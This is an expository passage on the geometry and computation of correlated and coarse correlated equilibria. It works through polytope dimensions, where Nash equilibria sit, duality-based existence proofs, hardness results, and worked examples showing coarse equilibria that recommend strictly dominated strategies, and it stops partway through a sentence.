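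*On the Dimensions of Correlated Equilibrium Polytopes of Generic Games* (Draisma, Hoyer and Portakal, 2026) confirms an earlier finding that the correlated equilibria of a generic 2×2 game, one without exceptional coincidences among its payoffs, form either a single point or a double pyramid. The Prisoner's Dilemma has a single correlated equilibrium. Brandenburg and colleagues work out a double pyramid for two drivers at a crossing, where a crash gives each driver a payoff of −99 and going while the other stops gives a payoff of 1. Three of the double pyramid's five vertices are Nash equilibria.

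### One point inside eight dimensions

In the Moulin–Vial game, the correlated and coarse sets could hardly differ more in size. Four of the twelve correlated constraints are enough to shrink the correlated set to a point. The constraint against playing top when told "bottom" is

> −2 · p(bottom, left) − p(bottom, middle) − 2 · p(bottom, right) ≥ 0.

No coefficient is positive, so all three probabilities must be zero. The column player's constraint against playing left when told "middle" makes the probabilities in the middle column zero in the same way. That leaves two cells in the middle row, (middle, left) and (middle, right). Their coefficients in the row player's constraint against playing top when told "middle" are −2 and −4, so their probabilities must also be zero. The only remaining cell besides (top, left) is (top, right), where the column player would gain 2 by switching to left,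 so all the probability must be on (top, left).

The coarse set has the full eight dimensions, as mixtures of two distributions show. One is Moulin and Vial's device, which gives probability 1/3 to each of (top, left), (middle, middle) and (bottom, right), and the other is uniform over all nine cells. Both have the same marginals, so the best fixed payoff is 8/3 for every mixture. The obedience payoff falls linearly from 4 to 19/9 as the uniform distribution gains weight, and it stays above 8/3 until that weight reaches 12/17.

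At equal weights, the three cells on the diagonal have probability 2/9 each and the other six have 1/18 each. Each player's expected payoff is 55/18, about 3.06, which is more than any fixed strategy earns. All nine probabilities are positive and all six coarse constraints hold strictly, so any small enough change to the probabilities that keeps their sum at 1 produces another coarse correlated equilibrium. These changes can be made in eight independent directions, so the set has dimension 8.

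### What dimension the correlated set can have

The same use of slack shows when a game's correlated equilibrium polytope has full dimension. Viossat (2003), in *Elementary Games and Games Whose Correlated Equilibrium Polytope Has Full Dimension*, proves that this happens if and only if some correlated equilibrium satisfies every nonvacuous incentive constraint strictly. A constraint is vacuous if the two strategies it compares always give the player the same payoff. If no equilibrium satisfies every nonvacuous constraint strictly, then at least one of these constraints holds with equality in every correlated equilibrium. Otherwise, each nonvacuous constraint would hold strictly in some equilibrium, and the average of those equilibria would satisfy them all strictly. A nonvacuous constraint that always holds with equality confines the polytope to a flat slice of the simplex, so the polytope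 has at least one dimension fewer than the simplex.

Draisma and colleagues proved in August 2026 which dimensions the correlated equilibrium polytope can have in a generic game. Deleting every strategy that has probability zero in all correlated equilibria leaves a smaller game with the same correlated equilibria. The smaller game's polytope either has full dimension or is a single point. For a generic 3×3 game, the dimension can therefore only be 0, 3, 5 or 8, where 3 and 5 occur when the deletion leaves a 2×2 or 2×3 game, respectively. This result settled and extended a conjecture that Brandenburg and colleagues had made for games in which one player has two strategies. Roger Myerson's older method, dual reduction, shrinks any game to one with a full-dimensional polytope, but it can lose some of the original equilibria.

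Their 3×3 example shows what a full-dimensional polytope can look like:

| | left | middle | right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **top** | 10, 12 | 15, 10 | 11, 13 |
| **middle** | 5, 9 | 4, 15 | 19, 8 |
| **bottom** | 18, 18 | 9, 17 | 13, 10 |

We can find the dimension of the correlated equilibrium polytope here from two Nash equilibria. One is the profile (bottom, left). In the other, the row player mixes top and middle with probabilities 7/10 and 3/10, and the column player mixes middle and right with probabilities 8/19 and 11/19. A lottery that picks the pure equilibrium with probability 1/20 and the mixed one with probability 19/20 is a correlated equilibrium that uses every strategy of both players, so no strategy needs deleting. The polytope has more than one point, so by the theorem it has dimension 8.

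The polytope has 79 vertices, 373 edges and 16 facets (faces of dimension 7). Twenty-one inequalities define it, twelve for incentives and nine for nonnegative probabilities, so five are redundant. Only one vertex gives positive probability to all nine cells. It is the Nash equilibrium in which the row player uses probabilities (49, 17, 4)/70 and the column player uses (13, 37, 59)/109.

Listing the vertices soon becomes impractical, because a short list of inequalities can describe a polytope with an enormous number of them. Stein and colleagues studied zero-sum games in which each player chooses one of 2n numbers, n positive and n negative, and one player pays the other the product of the two choices. The set of Nash equilibria in these games has n⁴ extreme points, while the number of vertices of the correlated equilibrium polytope grows factorially with n.

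### Where the Nash equilibria lie

Nau, Gomez Canovas and Hansen (2004), in *On the geometry of Nash equilibria and correlated equilibria*, proved that every Nash equilibrium of a nontrivial game lies on the boundary of the correlated equilibrium polytope. A game is nontrivial if at least one player's own choice affects that player's payoff. If a Nash equilibrium gives some profile probability zero, the constraint that this probability be nonnegative holds with equality. If it gives every profile positive probability, each player mixes all of their strategies and must be indifferent among them, so every incentive constraint holds with equality. In both cases, the equilibrium lies on a surface that bounds the polytope.

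When the polytope has full dimension, no Nash equilibrium lies in its interior. When it has lower dimension, every point is a boundary point, so the theorem holds trivially. The informative question is then whether a Nash equilibrium can lie outside the relative boundary, which corresponds to the edge of a sheet of paper.

The correlated equilibrium polytope has a Nash equilibrium in its relative interior if and only if the game is pre-tight. A game is pre-tight if, in every correlated equilibrium, a player who hears a recommendation is indifferent between it and all of his or her other coherent strategies, which are the strategies used in at least one correlated equilibrium. Nau and colleagues proved that this condition is necessary, and Viossat later proved in *The Geometry of Nash Equilibria and Correlated Equilibria* that it is also sufficient.

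Every two-player zero-sum game is pre-tight. In the following one, the column player loses what the row player wins:

| | left | middle | right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **top** | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| **bottom** | −1 | 1 | 0 |

In every correlated equilibrium of this game, the two rows are equally likely whatever recommendation the column player gets, and left and middle are equally likely whatever recommendation the row player gets. The correlated equilibria therefore form a line segment. The row player plays each row with probability 1/2 everywhere on the segment, while the column player plays left and middle with equal probability at one end and always plays right at the other. All these distributions are products, so every point on the segment is a Nash equilibrium, and every point except the two ends lies in the segment's relative interior.

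Viossat proves that almost every two-player game either has only one correlated equilibrium or has all its Nash equilibria on the relative boundary of the correlated equilibrium polytope. A game with only one correlated equilibrium is always pre-tight, because a single point is its own relative interior.

A Nash equilibrium on the boundary of the correlated equilibrium polytope may be a vertex, or it may lie in the middle of an edge or a face. In the 1990s, several researchers proved that the extreme Nash equilibria of two-player games are vertices. Rudov and colleagues proved that a regular Nash equilibrium is a vertex if and only if at most two players randomize. Regular equilibria change only slightly when payoffs change slightly, and in a generic game every Nash equilibrium is regular.

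Suppose three players each mix two actions in a Nash equilibrium and any others play pure strategies, so eight profiles have positive probability. A small change to those eight probabilities keeps the distribution in the polytope if it preserves their sum and keeps the six incentive constraints among the mixed actions at equality. These conditions are seven linear equations in eight unknowns, so at least one nonzero change satisfies them all. Moving a short distance in either direction along that change gives another correlated equilibrium. The Nash equilibrium therefore lies midway between two other points of the polytope and cannot be a vertex. If only two players mix, with two actions each, there are five equations in four unknowns, and such a change may not exist.

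Counting equations and unknowns can fail if the players mix different numbers of actions. With four actions for one player and two for each of two others, there are 17 equations for 16 probabilities. Rudov and colleagues rule this case out by showing that no regular equilibrium of that kind exists. The player mixing four actions must be indifferent among them, which places three conditions on the opponents' mixing probabilities, but the two opponents have only one free probability each. In general, an equilibrium with k ≥ 3 randomizing players lies within a face of dimension at least 2^(k−3), so the number of independent directions in which it might be improved grows quickly with k. In a generic game, some correlated equilibrium therefore has a strictly higher total payoff than any Nash equilibrium in which three or more players randomize.

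A three-player poker game that Nash analyzed is an older example. Stein and colleagues observe that its payoffs are rational, so the vertices of its polytope have rational coordinates. Its only Nash equilibrium uses irrational probabilities and therefore cannot be a vertex.

### Proving existence without a fixed point

Nash's theorem implies that the two larger sets are never empty, but its proof relies on a fixed-point theorem, which seems more than a system of linear inequalities should need. Sergiu Hart and David Schmeidler found a proof that uses only linear duality. Nau and McCardle (1990) independently found a similar proof somewhat later, in *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games*.

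Correlated equilibria can be described using a zero-sum game in which a mediator picks a strategy profile and a challenger picks a player, a recommendation j for that player and an alternative k. If the mediator's profile assigns j to the player, the challenger's payoff is the change in the player's payoff from switching to k, which may be negative. Otherwise the challenger's payoff is zero. A correlated equilibrium is a mixed strategy of the mediator against which no challenge has a positive expected payoff.

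The minimax theorem for zero-sum games lets us analyze the game as if the mediator chose after the challenger. The mediator has a single strategy that holds the challenger to zero against every challenge if, for each mixture of challenges, it has some reply that holds the challenger to zero. Such a reply is much easier to find because it only has to handle one known mixture.

Suppose the challenger gives weight α(j, k) to switching one player from strategy j to strategy k. Treat these weights as the rates at which probability flows between strategies in a Markov chain. Every finite Markov chain has a stationary distribution, under which the flow into each strategy equals the flow out of it. Let the player choose from this distribution, independently of the others. The challenger then credits the player with each strategy's payoff exactly as often as the challenger deducts it, so the total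 is zero. For example, if the weight is 2 from top to bottom and 1 from bottom to top, the player uses top with probability 1/3 and bottom with probability 2/3. Both flows are then 2/3, so the switches cancel. Doing this for every player gives a product distribution that holds this mixture of challenges to zero. By the minimax theorem, there is a single distribution, possibly correlated, that holds every mixture to zero or less.

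For coarse correlated equilibrium the reply is even simpler. The challenger names only a player and a fixed strategy, and each player copies the challenger's weights, scaled to sum to one, so the challenger is proposing the mix of strategies that the player already uses.

Viossat's 2003 paper uses almost the same game to show that the correlated equilibrium polytope has full dimension exactly when the mediator can give every challenge, except those based on vacuous constraints, a negative average payoff. Viossat's *Properties and applications of dual reduction* uses linear programming to prove that if a game has only one correlated equilibrium, that equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium.

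Nau and McCardle describe the challenger as an outside observer who bets with the players. By choosing a strategy, a player implicitly accepts a bet that it will do better than the alternatives. They show that a strategy profile has positive probability in some correlated equilibrium if and only if the observer cannot combine such bets so as never to lose and to win for certain when that profile occurs. A winning combination is therefore a short proof that a profile never occurs in a correlated equilibrium. One of their examples is a game due to Douglas Bernheim:

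| | left | middle | right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **top** | 0, 7 | 2, 5 | 7, 0 |
| **middle** | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | 5, 2 |
| **bottom** | 7, 0 | 2, 5 | 0, 7 |

Every strategy here is a best reply to some opposing strategy, so eliminating dominated strategies removes nothing. But the correlated equilibrium constraints still leave only one solution. When the eight constraints for recommendations of top, bottom, left and right are added together, each corner cell has coefficient −3, each cell in the middle of a side has −1, and the central cell has 0. The sum cannot be negative, so the eight outer cells all have probability zero, and the only correlated equilibrium puts all the probability on the central cell.

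### Finding the best and worst equilibrium

A linear program maximizes or minimizes a linear function subject to linear constraints. To find the best correlated equilibrium for some purpose, we attach a value v(r, c) to every cell and solve

> maximize the sum over r and c of p(r, c) · v(r, c)

subject to the correlated constraints, p(r, c) ≥ 0 and total probability 1. For the best coarse correlated equilibrium we use the coarse constraints instead, and for the worst we minimize. The value can be the players' total payoff, one player's payoff or the probability of a particular profile. Standard algorithms solve the program in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table. Finding even one Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is believed to be much harder, and finding a second is NP-complete, as Draisma and colleagues mention.

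An optimum always occurs at a vertex, though other points may also be optimal. In the 2×2 game above, the total payoff reaches its maximum of 5 along the whole edge between the two pure equilibria, and its minimum of 12/5 at the mixed equilibrium. The probability of (bottom, left) is highest at the vertex (3, 0, 2, 3)/8, where it is 1/4. No Nash equilibrium gives that cell a probability above 4/25.

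Rudov and colleagues give a case where the correlated optimum has a higher total payoff than every Nash equilibrium. It is a version of the game of Chicken:

| | left | right |
|---|---|---|
| **top** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **bottom** | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |

The four constraints require (top, right) and (bottom, left) each to be at least as likely as each of the other two cells. The highest total payoff that satisfies them is 16/3, reached by putting probability 1/3 on every cell except (top, left). The total is 5 at each pure Nash equilibrium and 4 at the mixed one.

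In the Moulin–Vial game, the correlated program has only one candidate, (top, left), with a total payoff of 6. The coarse program finds a best total of 9, the highest in the table, by giving (middle, middle) and (bottom, right) probability 1/2 each. Each player then expects 9/2, while the best fixed strategy earns 7/2. The solution isn't unique, because any split between those two cells from 1/4 : 3/4 to 3/4 : 1/4 also satisfies the constraints. The worst coarse correlated equilibrium has these probabilities:

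| | left | middle | right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **top** | 13/19 | 0 | 0 |
| **middle** | 0 | 1/19 | 0 |
| **bottom** | 0 | 4/19 | 1/19 |

Each player expects 48/19, about 2.53, so the total is 96/19, about 5.05. The row player would earn the same 48/19 by always playing top or always playing the middle row, so the coarse constraints against those two rows hold with equality. We can again use duality to check that no coarse correlated equilibrium has a lower total. If we multiply the coarse constraints against top and left by 33/38 and those against the middle row and the right column by 9/38, then subtract the results from the total payoff, at least 96/19 remains in every cell. The subtracted terms have a nonnegative average in any coarse correlated equilibrium, so the total is at least 96/19. A coarse correlated equilibrium can therefore leave both players worse off than the game's only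 Nash equilibrium, which gives each of them 3.

At a vertex, the number of profiles with positive probability is at most one more than the number of incentive constraints, because every equality that defines the vertex, apart from those constraints and the requirement that probabilities sum to one, sets some profile's probability to zero. For n players with m strategies each, a correlated equilibrium at a vertex therefore has at most n · m(m − 1) + 1 profiles with positive probability, the bound Rudov and colleagues give. The same count gives at most n · m + 1 for a coarse correlated equilibrium.

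### Games too large to write out

The linear program is efficient only relative to the size of the table. With 30 players and two strategies each, there are only 60 correlated constraints, but the program has an unknown for each of the 2³⁰ profiles, more than a billion in all. Many such games still have a short description. For instance, if each player's payoff depends on a few neighbors in a network, a small table for each player is enough.

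Christos Papadimitriou and Tim Roughgarden showed in 2008 how to compute a correlated equilibrium of such games in polynomial time. Anagnostides, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria*, state the two conditions the 2008 method needs. There must be an efficient way to compute expected payoffs when the players mix independently, and each player's number of strategies must be polynomial in the length of the game's description. The algorithm builds on the existence proof. It generates a manageable number of challenges, answers each with the product distribution from the Markov chain, and then finds a mixture of those products that is a correlated equilibrium, without ever writing out the billion probabilities.

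This method finds an equilibrium but gives no control over which one. Siddharth Barman and Katrina Ligett proved in 2015 that, in games with many players and a short description, it is NP-hard to find any coarse correlated equilibrium whose total payoff is higher than the worst one's. The same holds for correlated equilibria. So unless P = NP, the linear program that separates 96/19 from 9 in a 3×3 game has no efficient counterpart for these larger games in general.

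Two results from 2026 show that even finding any one equilibrium can be hard when the conditions of the 2008 method don't hold. Both concern PPAD, a class of search problems that always have a solution but that no known method solves in polynomial time. Finding a Nash equilibrium is among the hardest problems in the class.

Anagnostides and colleagues study games in which each player chooses a point from a polytope or a high-dimensional cube, so the pure strategies cannot be listed. They prove that if the answer must be a list of polynomially many profiles, computing an approximate correlated equilibrium of a polytope game is PPAD-complete, and so as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. An imitation game illustrates the idea. One player picks x and wants it to be close to the other's y, and the other wants y to be close to f(x) for a given function f. In a pure Nash equilibrium x = y = f(x),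 a fixed point of f. In a correlated equilibrium, each recommended x must be the average of the y's that may accompany it, and each y must be the average of f(x) over the x's that may accompany it. Every recommended x is therefore an average of values that f takes at recommended points. They call such a collection of points a fixed set and prove that finding one is PPAD-hard when f has many dimensions.

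For polytope games, their hardness result needs no conjecture if the required accuracy is exponentially fine. For coarser accuracy, it depends on the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture, which is roughly the claim that rough approximations to these problems are as hard to find as precise ones. OpenAI has announced a proof of this conjecture. They also show, without unproved assumptions, that any algorithm that learns about the cube games only by querying payoffs needs a nearly exponential number of queries.

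*The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for the coarse concept. In a Markov game, players move among states, and their choices affect both the payoffs and the next state. A stationary Markov equilibrium uses the same distribution of recommendations every time the players return to a state. Finding an approximate stationary Markov coarse correlated equilibrium is PPAD-complete, even with two players, two actions each and only one player influencing the next state. The constraints within a single state would be linear on their own, but a player's gain from deviating there also depends on the recommendations in later states. This couples the constraints of different states, so Hart and Schmeidler's duality argument no longer applies state by state. The problem becomes tractable again if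 the recommendations may change over time.

None of these hardness results assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT needs exponential time. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Lance Fortnow, 2026) reports that OpenAI refuted the conjecture in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof. The hardness results make no difference for a game whose payoff table fits in memory, since the linear program finds its best or worst correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium.

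## Finding dominated strategies in a coarse correlated equilibrium

Unlike a correlated equilibrium, a coarse correlated equilibrium can recommend strictly dominated strategies, and in some games it can recommend only those. Correlated equilibrium requires that a player cannot gain by obeying every recommendation except the dominated one, but coarse correlated equilibrium does not. How much dominated play a coarse correlated equilibrium can contain depends on how much the recommendations benefit the player who receives them.

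### Why a correlated equilibrium excludes strictly dominated strategies

Suppose d strictly dominates r′, and the mediator sometimes tells the row player to play r′. The constraint against switching from r′ to d is

> sum over c of p(r′, c) · [u₁(r′, c) − u₁(d, c)] ≥ 0.

Every bracket is negative and at least one of the probabilities is positive, so the sum is negative and the constraint fails.

A little more work covers a strategy that only a mixture dominates. The constraints mention only pure alternatives, and there may be no pure alternative that beats r′ against every column. But if σ is the dominating mixture, we can multiply the constraint against each d by σ(d) and add the results:

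> sum over c of p(r′, c) · [u₁(r′, c) − u₁(σ, c)] ≥ 0,

where u₁(σ, c) is the mixture's expected payoff against column c. Every bracket is again negative, so this combined inequality fails. If all the separate constraints held, their weighted sum would hold too, so at least one of them must fail. The player therefore gains by switching to one of the pure strategies in the mixture, though which one depends on the distribution. In Echenique and Friedenberg's game, a column player told "R" always gains by switching to L or to C.

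The proof extends to iterated elimination. A correlated equilibrium gives probability zero to every strategy deleted in the first round, so each recommendation comes with surviving strategies of the other players. If a strategy is strictly dominated in the smaller game, it therefore does worse than its dominator against every profile of the others that can accompany it. The player can still switch to the dominator in the original game, so the same proof applies. Repeating this for each round shows that a correlated equilibrium puts all its probability on profiles that survive the whole process. In the Moulin–Vial game, only (top, left) survives two rounds of deletion, so it is the unique correlated equilibrium.

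A correlated equilibrium can, however, include a weakly dominated strategy. If d weakly dominates r′, the brackets in the first inequality are negative or zero. The constraint then forces p(r′, c) to be zero for every column c against which d is strictly better, but it allows r′ against columns where the two strategies tie. Take the earlier example, in which top gives the row player 1 against both columns and bottom gives 1 against left but 0 against right, and suppose the column player gets 1 from left and 0 from right in either row. Then (bottom, left) is a Nash equilibrium, and so a correlated equilibrium, although top weakly dominates bottom. *Correlated Perfect Equilibrium* (2025) points out that both concepts allow this and defines a refinement that doesn't.

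### Where the proof breaks down

A dominated recommendation r′ adds a negative term to the coarse constraint against deviating to d, but the constraint can still hold if the gains from obeying other recommendations outweigh that term.

A player would always gain by playing d when told r′ and obeying every other recommendation. But this deviation depends on the recommendation, and the coarse constraints cover only deviations to a fixed strategy. The blog post *Coarse correlated equilibrium is too lax* describes this restriction using sealed envelopes. Each player receives an envelope containing a strategy and must either open it and play that strategy, or leave it sealed and choose freely. Players who could open the envelope before choosing would discard any dominated strategy they found.

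### Half the weight on a dominated row

Brandl gives a small example in which the column player always gets 0, so only the row player's constraints matter. The row player's payoffs are:

| | left | right |
|---|---|---|
| **top** | 4 | 0 |
| **middle** | 2 | 2 |
| **bottom** | 3 | 3 |

Bottom always gives the row player a payoff 1 higher than middle. The mediator nevertheless picks (top, left) with probability 1/2, and (middle, left) and (middle, right) with probability 1/4 each. The row player hears "middle" half the time and never hears "bottom".

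Obeying the mediator earns 4 half the time and 2 half the time, so O = 3. If the player ignores the mediator, the opponent still plays left with probability 3/4 and right with probability 1/4. Always playing top then earns 4 × 3/4 = 3, always playing middle earns 2, and always playing bottom earns 3, so B = 3. The distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium because no fixed strategy earns more than obeying.

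The recommendation "top" is valuable because top is risky and the mediator recommends it only with left, when it is sure to succeed. Compared with always playing bottom, an obedient player gains 1 when told "top" and loses 1 when told "middle". The two recommendations are equally likely, so obeying earns the same on average as always playing bottom. A player who could choose when to obey would play top when told "top" and bottom when told "middle", which earns S = (4 + 3)/2 = 3.5.

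No coarse correlated equilibrium of this game recommends middle more than half the time. Compared with always playing bottom, obedience gains 1 at (top, left), loses 3 at (top, right) and loses 1 anywhere in the middle row. The coarse constraint against bottom therefore requires

> p(top, left) ≥ 3 · p(top, right) + p(middle, left) + p(middle, right).

The middle row can have at most as much probability as (top, left), and together they cannot exceed 1.

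An obedient player can also earn more than any fixed strategy would, despite the dominated recommendations. In an example from *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, the row player gets 1 and 0 from A against the two columns, 0 and 2 from B, and −1 and 1 from C, so B always earns 1 more than C. The column player again always gets 0. The mediator picks A with the first column half the time, B with the second column a quarter of the time, and C with the second column the remaining quarter. Obeying earns 5/4, while the best fixed strategy, B, earns only 1. The mediator could therefore recommend C more often. If it replaced every "B" with "C", obeying would earn 1, the same as always playing B, and the distribution would still be a coarse correlated equilibrium.

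### Nothing but dominated strategies

*No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play* contains a game with a coarse correlated equilibrium in which neither player ever uses an undominated strategy. Two players each choose A or B and get 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Each choice also has a duplicate, A⁻ or B⁻, which counts as the same letter but costs the player who uses it a penalty ε. The row player's payoffs are as follows, and the column player's are the same with the roles exchanged:

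| | A | A⁻ | B | B⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **A⁻** | 1 − ε | 1 − ε | −ε | −ε |
| **B** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **B⁻** | −ε | −ε | 1 − ε | 1 − ε |

For any positive ε, A strictly dominates A⁻ and B strictly dominates B⁻. The mediator tosses a fair coin to choose between (A⁻, A⁻) and (B⁻, B⁻). Players who obey always match and always incur the penalty ε, so each earns 1 − ε. A player who always plays A, or always plays B, avoids the penalty but matches only half the time, so their expected payoff is 1/2. The distribution is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium if ε ≤ 1/2.

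Boone and Mertikopoulos use a penalty of 1/3 in *The Equivalence of Dynamic and Strategic Stability under Regularized Learning in Games*. Obeying then earns 2/3, so every fixed strategy earns at least 1/6 less. In the blog post's version, matching earns 3 and the penalty is 1, which is the same game with all payoffs multiplied by 3.

The mediator tells the players which letter to choose, and that information is worth 1/2 to each of them. The minus sign after the letter lowers each player's payoff by ε. Under the coarse concept, players can't accept the letter and ignore the minus sign, so they accept both as long as ε is at most 1/2.

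The same construction works in any game that has a coarse correlated equilibrium with O > B for some player. We can add a copy of one of that player's recommended strategies, with the player's own payoff lowered by δ and everyone else's payoffs unchanged. If the mediator recommends the copy instead of the original with total probability w, O falls by δw. B does not change, because the other players behave as before and the copy is a worse fixed strategy than the original. The other players' incentives do not change either, so the new distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium as long as δw is at most O − B. In the Battle of the Sexes with a single coin, O is 3/2 and B is 1 for each player, so copies with payoffs up to 1/2 lower could replace all the recommended strategies.

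*Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) shows that semicoarse correlated equilibria, which are defined by a different family of deviations, can also include strictly dominated strategies. Its example uses a duplicate with a penalty of 0.2, recommended with probability 0.2.

A coarse correlated equilibrium can put nearly all the probability on a single dominated strategy if that strategy is only slightly worse than the one that dominates it. *Learning Correlated Equilibria in Mean-Field Games* (Muller, Elie and colleagues, 2022) studies games with infinitely many identical players, each too small to affect the population as a whole. In one of these games, the payoff from action A is the share of the population playing A or C, the payoff from B is the share playing B, and the payoff from C is 0.05 less than from A. Suppose the mediator tells the whole population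 to play A, B or C with probabilities α, β and γ. Obeying earns 1 − γ/20 on average, and always playing A earns α + γ = 1 − β. Always playing B or C never does better than obeying, so the distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium whenever β ≥ γ/20. The mediator can therefore recommend C with probability 20/21 and B with probability 1/21. Obeying then loses 0.05 whenever the recommendation is C, but always playing A earns nothing whenever it is B, so the two have the same average payoff.

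### The Moulin–Vial game: a dominated strategy in every draw

One of the coarse correlated equilibria with the highest total payoff in the Moulin–Vial game picks (middle, middle) and (bottom, right) with probability 1/2 each. Each player expects 4.5, but would expect only 3.5 after switching to their best fixed strategy, which is the middle row or the right column. Yet in every draw, exactly one player uses a strictly dominated strategy, the column player at (middle, middle) and the row player at (bottom, right).

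In each draw, the player who isn't using a dominated strategy gets 7. The row player has good reason to obey "middle", because 7 is the highest payoff available against the middle column. The column player has the same reason to obey "right". But the middle row is iteratively dominated, because it is a good choice only if the column player uses a dominated strategy. The players never use top or left, the only strategies that survive iterated elimination.

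If the row player alone plays top when told "bottom", that player's expected payoff rises to (7 + 4)/2 = 5.5 and the column player's falls to (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5. If the column player also plays left when told "middle", the outcomes are (middle, left) and (top, right), and each player's expected payoff is 2.5, less than the 3 each gets at (top, left).

Any coarse correlated equilibrium with a higher total payoff than the 6 at (top, left) must include dominated strategies, because (top, left) has the highest total of the four profiles without them. No profile in the game has a total above 9, so if a fraction f of the draws contains a dominated strategy, the expected total is at most 6(1 − f) + 9f = 6 + 3f. A total of 8, or 4 for each player, therefore requires f to be at least 2/3. Moulin and Vial's device, which picks each diagonal cell with probability 1/3, reaches that total with f = 2/3, the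 minimum.

This can happen even when the players' interests do not conflict. *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play* also gives a game in which both players always receive the same payoff and iterated elimination leaves a single profile. The distribution that puts probability 1/3 on each of the three diagonal cells is still a coarse correlated equilibrium, although at least two of those cells do not survive elimination.

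### How much dominated play the recommendations can pay for

The three numbers O, B and S give a bound on how often a player can use dominated strategies. Let w be the total probability with which the mediator recommends strictly dominated strategies to the player. Suppose each of them loses at least δ, meaning that some other strategy, possibly mixed, pays at least δ more whatever the others do. Consider a player who plays that better strategy when told a dominated one and otherwise obeys. This player earns at least O + δw. Since S is the most that any response to the recommendations can earn,

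> δw ≤ S − O.

This holds for every joint distribution. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, O is at least B, so

> δw ≤ S − O ≤ S − B, and therefore w ≤ (S − B)/δ.

The probability of dominated play is at most the value of information divided by the smallest loss from a dominated strategy. In a correlated equilibrium, S = O, so the first inequality gives w = 0. This is another proof that correlated equilibria exclude dominated strategies.

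S − B is the sum of O − B, what the player gains by accepting the scheme, and S − O, what the player loses by obeying recommendations that are not best replies. The coarse constraints require only that O − B not be negative, so S − O can be as large as S − B. The mediator's bad recommendations can therefore cancel the whole value of its useful ones before the player prefers to ignore the mediator.

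The following table compares the bound with the actual probability of dominated play for one player in each example. For the game with infinitely many players, it uses the distribution that recommends C with probability 20/21.

| Example | O | B | S | δ | w | (S − B)/δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×2 game | 3 | 3 | 7/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Game with A, B and a dominated C | 5/4 | 1 | 3/2 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
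| Duplicates, ε = 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 3/2 |
| Duplicates, ε = 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Infinitely many players | 20/21 | 20/21 | 1 | 1/20 | 20/21 | 20/21 |
| Moulin–Vial, two cells | 9/2 | 7/2 | 11/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 2 |

The bound is exact in the 3×2 game, in the game with duplicates at ε = 1/2, and in the game with infinitely many players. In each, O = B, so the player gains nothing by accepting the scheme, and every recommendation that is not a best reply is a dominated strategy that loses exactly δ. The bound is not exact in the second row because the player gains 1/4 by accepting the scheme.

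In the Moulin–Vial game, the bound of 2 is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. The bound is this high because the player keeps a gain of 1 and because δ is the smallest loss against any column. Bottom loses only 1 against the middle column, but the mediator recommends it only with right, where it loses 2. If we know the distribution, we can replace δw in the first inequality with the actual expected loss, 2 × 1/2 = 1, which equals S − O.

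For the game with duplicates, the bound gives the largest possible w for every penalty. No payoff exceeds 1, so S is at most 1. The opponent chooses one of the two letters at least half the time, so B is at least 1/2. The value of information is therefore at most 1/2 in any distribution, and w is at most 1/(2ε). For penalties above 1/2, the mediator reaches this limit by tossing a fair coin for the letter and adding the minus sign to both recommendations with probability 1/(2ε). With a penalty of 1, the players can use dominated strategies half the time, and with a penalty of 2, a quarter of the time.

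Equilibria computed numerically usually satisfy their constraints only approximately. In an approximate correlated equilibrium, where S exceeds O by at most η, w is at most η/δ. A dominated strategy that loses very little may therefore keep a noticeable probability, although an exact correlated equilibrium would exclude it. In an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium, where O may fall short of B by up to η, w is at most (S − B + η)/δ.

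### What the coarse constraints still exclude

The coarse constraints do exclude some dominated play. Suppose every strategy the mediator may recommend to a player is either some strategy d or strictly dominated by d. In the coarse constraint against d, a recommendation of d contributes zero and any other recommendation contributes a negative amount, so the constraint holds only if the mediator always recommends d.

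If a player has a strictly dominant strategy, they play it with probability 1 in every coarse correlated equilibrium, as Brandl notes. The bound gives the same result. The dominant strategy is the best reply to every recommendation, so hearing the recommendation gives the player no advantage, and S = B and w = 0. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only coarse correlated equilibrium is for both players to defect.

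We can apply this result repeatedly. Once one player's dominant strategy has probability 1, we can delete that player's other strategies. Another player may then have a strictly dominant strategy in the smaller game, which must also have probability 1. A coarse correlated equilibrium therefore puts no probability on strategies removed by iterated elimination, as long as each step leaves some player with only one strategy. In the Moulin–Vial game, the first round deletes only one of each player's three strategies, so the argument does not apply. Without bottom and the middle column, top and left would be dominant and (top, left) would be the only coarse correlated equilibrium.

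The mediator also can't recommend the same strictly dominated strategy every time, because the player would do better by committing to the strategy that dominates it. If the dominating strategy is a mixture, at least one pure strategy in it earns more than obeying. More generally, a recommendation that never changes conveys no information, so it must be a best reply to the others' average play. Similarly, Muller and colleagues prove that in games with infinitely many players, if a coarse correlated equilibrium always recommends the same distribution of play to the population, that distribution is a Nash equilibrium.

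A mediator who recommends only dominated strategies must therefore use at least two, and no single strategy, pure or mixed, can dominate all of them. This explains the threshold in the game with duplicates. A fair coin toss between A and B earns 1/2 against every column. If the penalty is above 1/2, A⁻ and B⁻ always earn less than 1/2, so the coin toss dominates both. If the penalty is below 1/2, no strategy dominates both, because each earns more than 1/2 when it matches.

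It also follows that Brandl's example has the smallest possible size. A player with only two strategies, one of them strictly dominated, has a strictly dominant strategy, so the player with the dominated strategy needs at least three. The other player needs at least two, since otherwise the first player could not learn anything from a recommendation about what the other will do.

### A linear program for the largest dominated weight

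To find out how much dominated play the coarse concept allows in a particular game, we first need to know which strategies are strictly dominated. For each strategy r′ of the row player, we solve

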